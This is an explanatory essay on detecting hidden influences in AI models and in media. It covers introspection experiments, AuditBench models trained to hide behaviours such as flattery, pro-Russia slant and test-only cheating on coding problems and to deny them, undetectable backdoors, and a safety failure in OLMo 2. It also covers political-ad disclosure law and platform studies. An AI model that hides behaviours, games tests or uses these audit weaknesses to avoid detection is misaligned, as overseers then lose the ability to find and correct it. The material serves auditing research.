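A model that attributed every answer to the cue would have 100% hits and 100% false alarms, and would score zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. In Hase and Potts's own comparison, the gain was 27 points, compared with 5 for an earlier method that trains models only to mention cues that affected them.

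The researchers trained the models on six kinds of cue and also tested them on six others. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an option, so the models had learned something narrower than reporting whatever influenced them. The training also isn't meant to make a model less deferential, so a trained model may follow the professor as often as before but now say so.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that another training method improved how models handled misleading hints in mathematics problems, even though the models had not seen such hints in training. This is encouraging, but the evidence for both methods comes from cues that researchers wrote into a prompt, so it does not show that a model could report a slant it had picked up from its training data.

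### Can a model detect a change inside itself?

To report an influence of that kind, a model would need some access to its own workings. Asking a model whether it has this access isn't a good test, because models are trained on many human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore changed something inside the model and checked whether its reports changed too.

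As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when someone asked about a concept, such as bread, and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents the concept. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as correct only if the model answered yes before mentioning the concept and then named it.

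At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

A detection is therefore good evidence. With zero false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, but even at that rate a correct detection would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. When the model detects nothing, the ratio is about 0.8, which lowers a 50% suspicion only to 44%.

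In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it called the word intentional. Its report depended on its internal state, as a genuine introspective report should, so someone able to alter that state could get the model to describe words it hadn't chosen as intentional.

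Two later studies used open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mainly used Google's Gemma 3. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model. They injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and removed it before asking the question.

| Model | Said yes after an injection | Said yes with no injection |
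|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (also had to name the concept) | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3, before training as an assistant | 40% to 42% | 42% |
| Gemma 3, after training as an assistant | 11% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen, after reading about how models might introspect | 40% | 0.8% |

Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma answered yes equally often whether or not there was anything to detect, so its answers provided no evidence. Removing the tendency to refuse made detection much more common, perhaps because assistants learn in training to deny having thoughts, but it also caused some false alarms.

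The Qwen results show how sensitive these reports are to the prompt. Llama 70B, a larger model, fell from 75% to 38% accuracy when given the same background text that had helped Qwen. Guessing would score 50%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found a clear signal of the injection in Qwen's later-middle layers, but it weakened in the last few layers before the output. A model can therefore wrongly answer "no" even when someone inspecting its activations could find the information.

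It is unclear how much of this would apply to the influences people worry about. An injected pattern clashes with the surrounding text, and the models may be detecting the clash. A slant from training data wouldn't stand out this way, because it is part of the weights that process every sentence. Lindsey describes the experimental setting as unnatural and says that failures of introspection remain the norm.

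### People and models compared

Both people and models can give a standard explanation in place of the real one. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That is the usual explanation for such a sum, much as quality was for choosing stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study. Šekrst and Geld (2026) also draw the parallel with human introspection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, and warn against treating text that accompanies a process as a report on that process.

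People and AI models may give similar explanations for different reasons. A person's explanation may be wrong because she never paid attention to what influenced her, while a model may omit a cue that it discussed earlier in its own reasoning.

The most useful difference is that an investigator can rerun a model without the cue instead of relying on its account. Suppose the woman's assistant mentions the cost to poor families in 70 of 100 runs with the suspicious instruction and in 30 of 100 without it. The instruction raises the chance of a mention by 40 percentage points. If it never prevents a mention, there is a 57% chance (40/70) that a given mention in the runs with the instruction is due to it. An investigator can't calculate such a figure for the woman herself.

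The rerun tests only a cue that the investigator thought to remove. If an assistant has read her e-mail, her notes and several web pages, many cues could have influenced its answer, and removing them one at a time could miss an influence that several of them exert together.

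## How AI models are inspected for hidden behaviour

Rerunning a model with a sentence removed only works if someone already suspects that sentence. An inspector with no particular suspicion has to search for odd behaviour, and her methods depend on her access. Anyone can ask a chatbot questions, but she needs the model's weights to read its internal activity and the training data to trace an answer to the documents behind it.

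### What clean tests rule out

Suppose a chatbot slants its answers to a share *p* of the questions people ask, and an inspector tries *n* of those questions at random. Each one has a 1 − *p* chance of getting a normal answer, so the chance that she sees nothing wrong is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 3 in 10,000 and she asks 10,000 questions, the chance that every test comes back clean is about 5%. After 10,000 clean tests, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. If she runs some other large number of tests, *n*, and all are clean, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

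| Clean tests | Highest plausible share of slanted answers | At 100 million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Lowering that limit to 100 a day would take 3 million tests with no hidden behaviour found, and someone would have to judge every answer.

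The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every slanted answer she sees. If she spots only one in ten, the assistant could still be giving up to 300,000 slanted answers a day after passing 10,000 tests. She would be especially likely to miss a slant that appears only in how often the assistant mentions the cost to poor families.

The bound also applies only to questions like the ones she tested. If one question in 100,000 is about drinks taxes, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 random questions will include none. She could ask 300 questions about drinks taxes, and if all the answers were clean, that would show that at most about 1% of answers on that subject are slanted, but she would have to think to test that subject.

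Small differences between test prompts and real ones can change whether a model behaves safely. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports an example in OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data. The model reliably refused harmful requests presented on their own, as they are in standard safety tests. When the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", which is common in real use, it complied about 7% of the time. Tests without such instructions, however many were run, would not have revealed this rate.

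### AuditBench

An inspector can do better than asking random questions by following up on anything odd. To measure how well this works, researchers need models with a hidden behaviour that they know about and the inspector doesn't. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model.

Each model has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the subject or the user. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another is sceptical of AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

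The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on *demonstrations*, 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on *descriptions*, 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

At this stage the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A weaker version of this denial training used only examples of the model not revealing the behaviour. A stronger version also included admissions as examples of what to avoid. The researchers combined each of the two teaching methods with each version of denial training, which produced four models for each behaviour.

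The investigator was itself an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each target and each set of tools. Besides ordinary chat, the investigator could have one of several tools that change how it prompts the target:

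- *Prefilling* makes the target begin its answer with words the investigator chooses.
- *User sampling* makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- *Text completion* gives the target plain text to continue, with no sign that it is in a chat.

| What the investigator had | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
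| Chat and records of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |

The three tools didn't help until a second model took over writing many varied prompts for them. The investigator had used them badly on its own. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, and it often used prefilling to supply words the target would probably have said anyway.

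User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic. When the target had to write a user's message, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training conversations included many such users. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with chat alone.

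How the models had learned the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. On models that had learned from descriptions and had the weaker denial training, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average across all the tools, and in 86.6% with text completion and a second model. The higher rate is probably because text completion prompts a model to write the sort of document it was trained on. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger denial training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

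These rates can be used to estimate how much a failed investigation should reduce suspicion of a model. Suppose that an investigator who doesn't find the hidden behaviour reports the model as clean, and that models without hidden behaviour always get a clean report. For the easiest models and the best tool, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.134, which lowers the probability of hidden behaviour from 50% to 12%. For the hardest models, the average ratio is 0.778, which lowers it only to 44%. An inspector who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which figure applies.

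The experiment didn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report hidden behaviour in an ordinary model, because all 56 models had something to find and the investigator always had to make ten guesses. It is therefore generous to assume that it would never make this mistake. Counting one right guess in ten as a success is also lenient, because anyone acting on the results would still have to rule out nine wrong guesses.

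### Reading a model's activations

With access to the weights, an inspector can record a model's activations while it processes text. The hard part is turning millions of numbers into something a person can read. Sheshadri and colleagues tried four kinds of tool for this:

- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable topics, and lists the strongest ones.
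- The *logit lens* shows which words the model would produce if it stopped computing partway through.
- An *activation oracle* is a second model trained to describe activations in ordinary language.
- *Steering* adds a pattern to the activations, for example one associated with honest answers, and shows how the model's reply changes.

Tools of this kind raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from descriptions and had the weaker denial training. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same denial training. After the stronger denial training, the investigator did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone, but each comparison is based on only 14 models and could easily be off by that much.

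The sparse autoencoder did help with the model that is sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the investigator then succeeded in 8 runs. But prefilling and text completion, with a second model writing the prompts, each succeeded in 15 runs, and neither requires an inspector to read activations.

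An investigator may also fail to use evidence from inside a model. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it was given. The autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have understood the hint, so part of this weakness may disappear as models improve.

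Models steered towards honesty often admitted to bad behaviour that they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, below the 35.5% for ordinary chat. An admission obtained this way is weak evidence, since models without the behaviour make it too.

It isn't clear whether hidden behaviours in real models would be easier or harder to find than those in the AuditBench models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on a narrow set of examples left readable traces in a model's activations. A slant picked up gradually from trillions of words may leave less distinct traces. But nobody trains a model to conceal a slant they don't know about, and concealment was part of what made the AuditBench models difficult. The results also come mostly from one base model and one investigator, so the ranking of the tools is more informative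 than the exact percentages.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up its teacher's traits from data such as number lists. The likelihood-ratio test for subliminal learning requires a good guess at the teacher's system prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents a way to recover something close to that prompt from the data alone.

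They start from a property of the teacher's prompt. Give the model a candidate prompt *s*, and score it by how surprising the dataset is under that prompt:

L(s) = the average of −log(probability of each response, given s).

On average, no prompt can score lower than *s\**, the prompt the teacher actually had. For example, suppose the true prompt makes the teacher write an odd number 60% of the time. A candidate prompt that also implies 60% scores 0.673, while one that implies 50% scores 0.693 and one that implies 70% scores 0.696. Over thousands of responses, these small differences are enough to tell a good candidate from a bad one.

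Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Hu and colleagues narrow the search with a method called SALVE:

1. They put a block of adjustable numbers where the system prompt would normally go, and tune them until the model finds the dataset as unsurprising as possible. The model's weights don't change.
2. They ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the numbers into words.
3. They build up the text one sentence at a time. In each round they sample many possible next sentences and keep the four versions with the lowest scores.

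The model often gives a generic answer, such as that it is a helpful assistant. The third step checks each answer against the data, so the method doesn't depend on the answers being accurate.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, running it five times for each animal. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One prompt recovered from the cat data described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also asks the model to put the numbers into words named the animal in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other prompt-search methods never did. SALVE's prompts scored 0.437 on average, about three-quarters of the way from the average score with no prompt (0.523) to the average with the true prompt (0.410).

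SALVE also found the teacher's preferred animal in datasets that had hardly changed the student. The trait therefore seems to be present in the data whether or not a particular student picks it up, which bears on the dispute over whether subliminal learning is a quirk of one training method. Hu and colleagues got two Llama models that had barely responded to such data to acquire the preference, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens (fragments of text) to the system prompt or by training only the part of the model that converts words into numbers. A company that tested the student and found nothing could still pass the trait on by reusing the data in a different way.

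When the researchers mixed unrelated numbers into the lists, SALVE still named the animal at least some of the time, as long as the mixture affected the student. It was much less reliable when they had biased the teacher by altering its activations rather than prompting it. In about a third of those runs, the search tried a text that named the animal but selected another that fitted the data better. A bias created by altering activations may have no good description in words.

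The most realistic test used a common kind of real training data, pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to make a model sycophantic, though no single pair looked suspicious. They selected another set to make models malicious. They then gave the recovered text to an AI auditor, which had to guess how training on the data would change a model.

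For most of the five student models, the auditor could identify the trait from the text produced by at least one of three attempts. It almost never identified either trait from text recovered from randomly chosen pairs, so the method doesn't seem to produce many false alarms of this kind. But the method does produce nonsense, such as a text recovered from the sycophancy data that contained a promise of compliments followed by opinions about carbs.

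Someone had deliberately put an effect into each of these datasets. An ordinary dataset may affect a model in dozens of ways, and one short text would probably capture only the strongest. If a slant on drinks taxes were the twentieth strongest, the inspector would be unlikely to see it.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. They have the same teacher produce datasets for several different tasks, train a separate copy of the base model on each, and record how the weights change. The teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills each task requires should vary.

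Suppose the trait contributes an average of 1 to the change, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill contributes an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 3. The average change mostly reflects the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (the standard deviation squared) gives 1/0.01 = 100 for the trait and 5/9, or about 0.6, for the skill, so the trait stands out.

To find out what the resulting direction means, the researchers push the model's weights far along it and ask unrelated questions. In their experiments, the model then mentioned its favourite animal in its answers. Smaller adjustments could remove the preference without harming the model's performance on its tasks.

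The calculation produces a direction even when the teacher has no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one small model, and the teacher had the same preference in every task. A teacher that was biased only when writing about drinks taxes might leave no consistent change to find. The method also requires a teacher that can generate new datasets, so it is more suitable for a company that trains on its own models' output than for an outsider with a single downloaded dataset.

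### Tracing an answer to training documents

An inspector who has the training data can look for the documents an answer came from. The most accessible tool for this is Ai2's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which anyone can use on the institute's models. After a model answers a question, the user clicks a button, and the tool highlights phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them.

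For the largest model described, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. This takes about four and a half seconds on average because Ai2 has already sorted the text alphabetically from every starting point, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool keeps only the longest and most unusual matches, to avoid highlighting common phrases such as "on the other hand", and retrieves up to ten documents for each match. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Ai2's announcement that the tool also works with the newer Olmo 3 models.

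Suppose OLMoTrace found a sentence from the soft-drink association's article in an answer about drinks taxes. The match would show that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but not that it affected the answer. The model might have learned the sentence from nine other documents, or produced it by combining common words predictably. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes, and GeekWire quotes Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 as saying, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause".

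Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because a model can repeat an article's argument in different words, and a preference for owls learned from lists of numbers would leave no phrase to match.

*Data attribution* methods try to estimate the effect itself. Many of them use gradients. The gradient of a document is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that document more probable. If training takes a small step of size η in that direction, the log-probability of a given answer changes by approximately

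η × (gradient of the document · gradient of the answer).

The product in brackets is large when the two gradients point the same way. An inspector can calculate it for every document and rank the documents by estimated influence. Other methods work without gradients and rank documents by their similarity to the answer, either in wording or in the activations they produce.

Training data attribution methods don't agree very well on which documents are most responsible for a model's answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information gave moderately similar rankings. Rankings from methods that use different kinds had little in common, though the amount of overlap depended on the task. An inspector who names the ten documents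 most responsible for an answer might therefore name a different ten with another method. The study compared the methods with each other and not with the documents' true effects, so it doesn't show which method is best.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) knew the true cause of the behaviour he studied. He trained a small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. The model learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" because some early attempts that did so received a bonus. He then used several attribution methods to rank the training steps by how much each had contributed to this behaviour.

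The methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well. On two of three training runs, it matched or beat the best method. The methods had identified when the model was learning something, but not which attempts taught it the strange answer. Nautiyal's rankings of individual attempts changed from one training run to the next, and even when he repeated the analysis on the same model. These results cover one artificial behaviour in one small model, but any attribution study could include the comparison with gradient size as a check.

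The reliable way to establish that suspect data affects a model's behaviour is to remove the data and train the model again. In an earlier version of Nautiyal's experiment, removing the attempts that had earned the bonus reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing.

Xiao and Aranguri did this for the behaviour they had found in OLMo 2, which nobody had planted. It emerged in a training stage that used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They compared the model's activations for its answers before and after this stage, then looked for training pairs whose better and worse answers differed in the same way. Among the closest matches were pairs in which the better answer complied with a harmful request and the worse one refused. The labels came from automatic grading by another AI model.

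Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced them by 78%. These pairs were clearly a large part of the cause. The remaining harmful answers may have come from lower-ranked pairs, or from something the method doesn't detect.

The researchers did not know in advance what to look for. They grouped ordinary user prompts by which training pairs seemed to explain the change in the model's answers. One group showed the harmful behaviour, and another showed a habit of putting titles in bold. This is the best evidence here that an inspection can find a natural behaviour that standard tests miss. The inspection required the training data, a copy of the model from before the training stage, and enough computing power to retrain a model with 7 billion weights. For the best-known commercial chatbots, outsiders have neither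 the training data nor the earlier copy of the model.

### Behaviour that efficient tests can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

An efficient test is one a computer can finish in a reasonable time, so the result covers every practical method, including ones not yet invented. However, the result applies to *classifiers*, which sort inputs into categories such as loans to approve and loans to refuse, not to chatbots. The strongest version, in which the inspector sees all the weights and the training data and still finds nothing, covers only some simple kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular ways of training.

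The proof also describes what a skilled and dishonest developer could do deliberately. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour by accident. State media in the training data, badly labelled pairs of answers and careless system prompts are not designed to defeat tests, and researchers have found the effects of all three. Practical obstacles matter more for influences of this kind. There are too few tests, nobody has thought to ask some of the questions, and outsiders can't see the training data.

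A clean inspection deserves less weight if the developer might be dishonest. If a behaviour is hidden in the way the proof describes, every efficient test is about as likely to come back clean as it would be for an honestly trained model, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however many tests the inspector runs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for safeguards that don't rely on detection. One is to verify that the developer trained the model as agreed, but this requires the developer's cooperation and is much harder when the developer also decides how to train it.

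## What disclosure rules and outside audits show about media and platforms

The woman who read the soft-drink article can get help investigating it. A law can require the trade association to put its name on the page, and researchers with access to a platform's records can estimate how many people saw the article and whether it changed their opinions.

| Tool | What it can show | What it leaves open |
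|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship label or advertisement register | Who paid | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Provenance mark on a file | What made the file, and sometimes who edited it | Who paid for it, and whether it is accurate |
| Researchers' access to platform data | Who probably saw it | What they would have thought otherwise |
| Randomised experiment | Whether opinions changed on average | Whose opinions changed |

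None of these tools directly shows whether the message would have been the same if the facts had been different, though knowing who paid for it is a useful clue. The European Union has recent laws on the first three and also bans some kinds of manipulation by AI.

### Who paid for an advertisement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets rules for political advertising. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission, which published guidelines two days earlier. Its definition of political advertising covers messages from parties and candidates, and any message "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum or legislation, down to the local level. Journalism is exempt unless someone pays specifically for the piece.

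If the woman's city were in the EU and its council were debating the drinks tax, the article would probably count as a political advertisement. The website would then have to publish several things with it:

- a statement that it is a political advertisement
- the name of the sponsor, and of anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor
- the vote or law it concerns
- whether anyone used personal data to decide who would see it
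- a notice, or a link to one, giving the amount spent, whether the money came from inside the EU and, where possible, the number of views.

Publishers must keep these notices for seven years. Online advertisements also go into a public European register. The Commission had until 10 April 2026 to set the register's technical rules. Journalists, election observers and approved researchers can ask companies for their records and should normally get an answer within a month. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

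However, much of this information comes from the sponsor, who declares whether the advertisement is political and who controls the organisation that placed it. Advertising companies must make reasonable efforts to keep accurate records. But they only have to demand a correction from the sponsor when a declaration is "manifestly erroneous", so a false declaration that looks plausible could go uncorrected.

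The association could also avoid the rules legally. Suppose it gives a think tank a general grant, and one of the think tank's economists writes an unpaid newspaper article against the tax. Nobody paid for that particular article, so it would probably count as ordinary editorial content and need no label.

### How Google and Meta responded

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did the same in July 2025. Both companies complained of legal uncertainty and requirements that were hard to put into practice. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists objections that support some of their complaints: that the definition of political advertising is too broad, that small companies will struggle to comply, and that the rules may discourage speech on subjects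 such as abortion while a law is under discussion.

A campaign can no longer openly buy political advertisements on Facebook in the EU, but its supporters can still post for free, and someone can still buy an advertisement without declaring it as political. If an investigator finds no Facebook advertisements about a drinks tax in the political register, there may have been no campaign, or the campaign may have used other means, such as unpaid posts or undeclared advertisements.

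A second law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, helps with undeclared advertisements. It makes platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU keep a public register of all their advertisements, including commercial ones. Each entry must name the advertiser and whoever paid, and give the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. An undeclared advertisement against the tax should therefore still be in Meta's general register, although the investigator would have to find it among millions of others. The register also has to work properly. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its advertisement register and for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

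### Where an item came from

A photograph or video can carry a record of its own history. The best-known system is Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file.
2. It attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, and signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key.
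3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone has since altered the picture without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer fits.

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key vouched for the record. It doesn't show that the caption is true or that the photographer chose a typical scene. People can remove the record by taking a screenshot, so a picture without one could be a forgery or an ordinary photo.

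A *watermark* is harder to remove. The AI system that generates a picture or text slightly adjusts the pixels or word choice to leave a pattern that a detector can recognise. Heavy editing or paraphrasing can still destroy the pattern.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that generate content with AI to mark it so that software can detect its origin. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must disclose that it is artificial. These duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since changed parts of the Act's timetable.

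AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The trade association could therefore have a chatbot write its article, get an editor to check it and publish it without an AI label. Even with the label, readers would not learn who had paid for the article.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

Platforms have the best records of who saw what. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data from the largest platforms. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study a risk to society, such as interference in elections. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

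During the 2016 American election campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter account names and answer political surveys. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed over eight months and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian. They then compared each person's opinions in April with their opinions just before the election.

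Most people in the sample had at least one Russian post in their feed, usually because someone they followed had shared it. But 1% of the sample, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

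Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

That limit isn't very tight. Eady and colleagues mention a field experiment in which targeted advertisements on political issues moved opinions by about 0.01 SD, a twentieth of the limit. Their own study could not have detected an effect that small, so it rules out large shifts in opinion but not shifts of the size that campaigns usually achieve.

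The estimate for votes is more informative. Exposure was associated with a 0.18 percentage point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. Eady and colleagues compare the upper end with Trump's narrowest decisive win, by 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

The comparison needs two adjustments. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, which doubles the 0.78. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the overall margin would change by about 0.33 points (0.78 × 2 × 0.21). This estimate assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin resembled those in the sample and were as likely to vote as everyone else. Even so, the estimate suggests that the posts are unlikely to have decided the state by persuading the people who received them.

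The study was observational, so something else could have hidden an effect. If the people who saw many Russian posts would otherwise have drifted towards Clinton, the posts might have prevented that shift without causing any visible change. The researchers also knew which posts were available in people's feeds but not which ones they read, and they would have counted any Russian accounts that Twitter had missed as ordinary users. Errors like these tend to make a real effect look smaller.

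Because so few people had most of the exposure, the results also provide little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The study did not cover Facebook or the hacking of Democratic Party emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election.

The case against a large effect rests as much on the exposure figures as on the surveys. The posts had little opportunity to win Trump new votes because they went mainly to strong Republicans and were heavily outnumbered by posts from news media and politicians. Someone with the right data could establish this without knowing what any voter would have thought without seeing the posts.

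### The Facebook experiment and the changing feed

Experiments can measure average effects much more reliably, but an outsider normally needs the platform's help to run one. Meta worked with university researchers on a series of studies of the 2020 American election. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the outside researchers as fully independent and unpaid by the company.

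Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested whether the algorithm that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram affects what people see and believe (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, *Science*, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not change significantly. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying the research showed the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact" on polarisation or political attitudes.

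Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had changed its usual ranking around the election. It made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, some of which pushed untrustworthy news down the feed. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

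Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. For every 100 units of such content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed therefore had about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 divided by 0.76). The usual algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%.

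This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The experiment also started 40 days before the election, so the emergency measures could have affected only about its last 50 days. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in false claims about the election may have affected their estimate.

The timing of Meta's measures also makes their effect hard to judge. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, drawing on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Meta stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on 30 November and withdrew several other measures in early December. It brought some of them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. But Bagchi and colleagues found that trustworthy news had gained ground on untrustworthy news from election day until early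 March. Either other measures stayed in place throughout, or something besides the measures contributed. Outsiders can't tell which, because the full list and its dates are not public.

Guess and colleagues accepted in their published reply that a different algorithm might have produced different results, and they had included a similar caution in their original paper. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they said they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and that their overall conclusions still stood.

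Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told the journal that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reproduces a Wall Street Journal report in which Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, said no correction was necessary. *Science* nevertheless published a correction by Guess (2024) that December.

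Despite the criticism, random assignment makes the comparison between the two feeds fair for those three months. But Clegg used the study to make a claim about Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times, which it can't support. The finding on attitudes was always narrow too, because it covered three months of a different ranking for people who had used Facebook for years and whose friends kept the old ranking.

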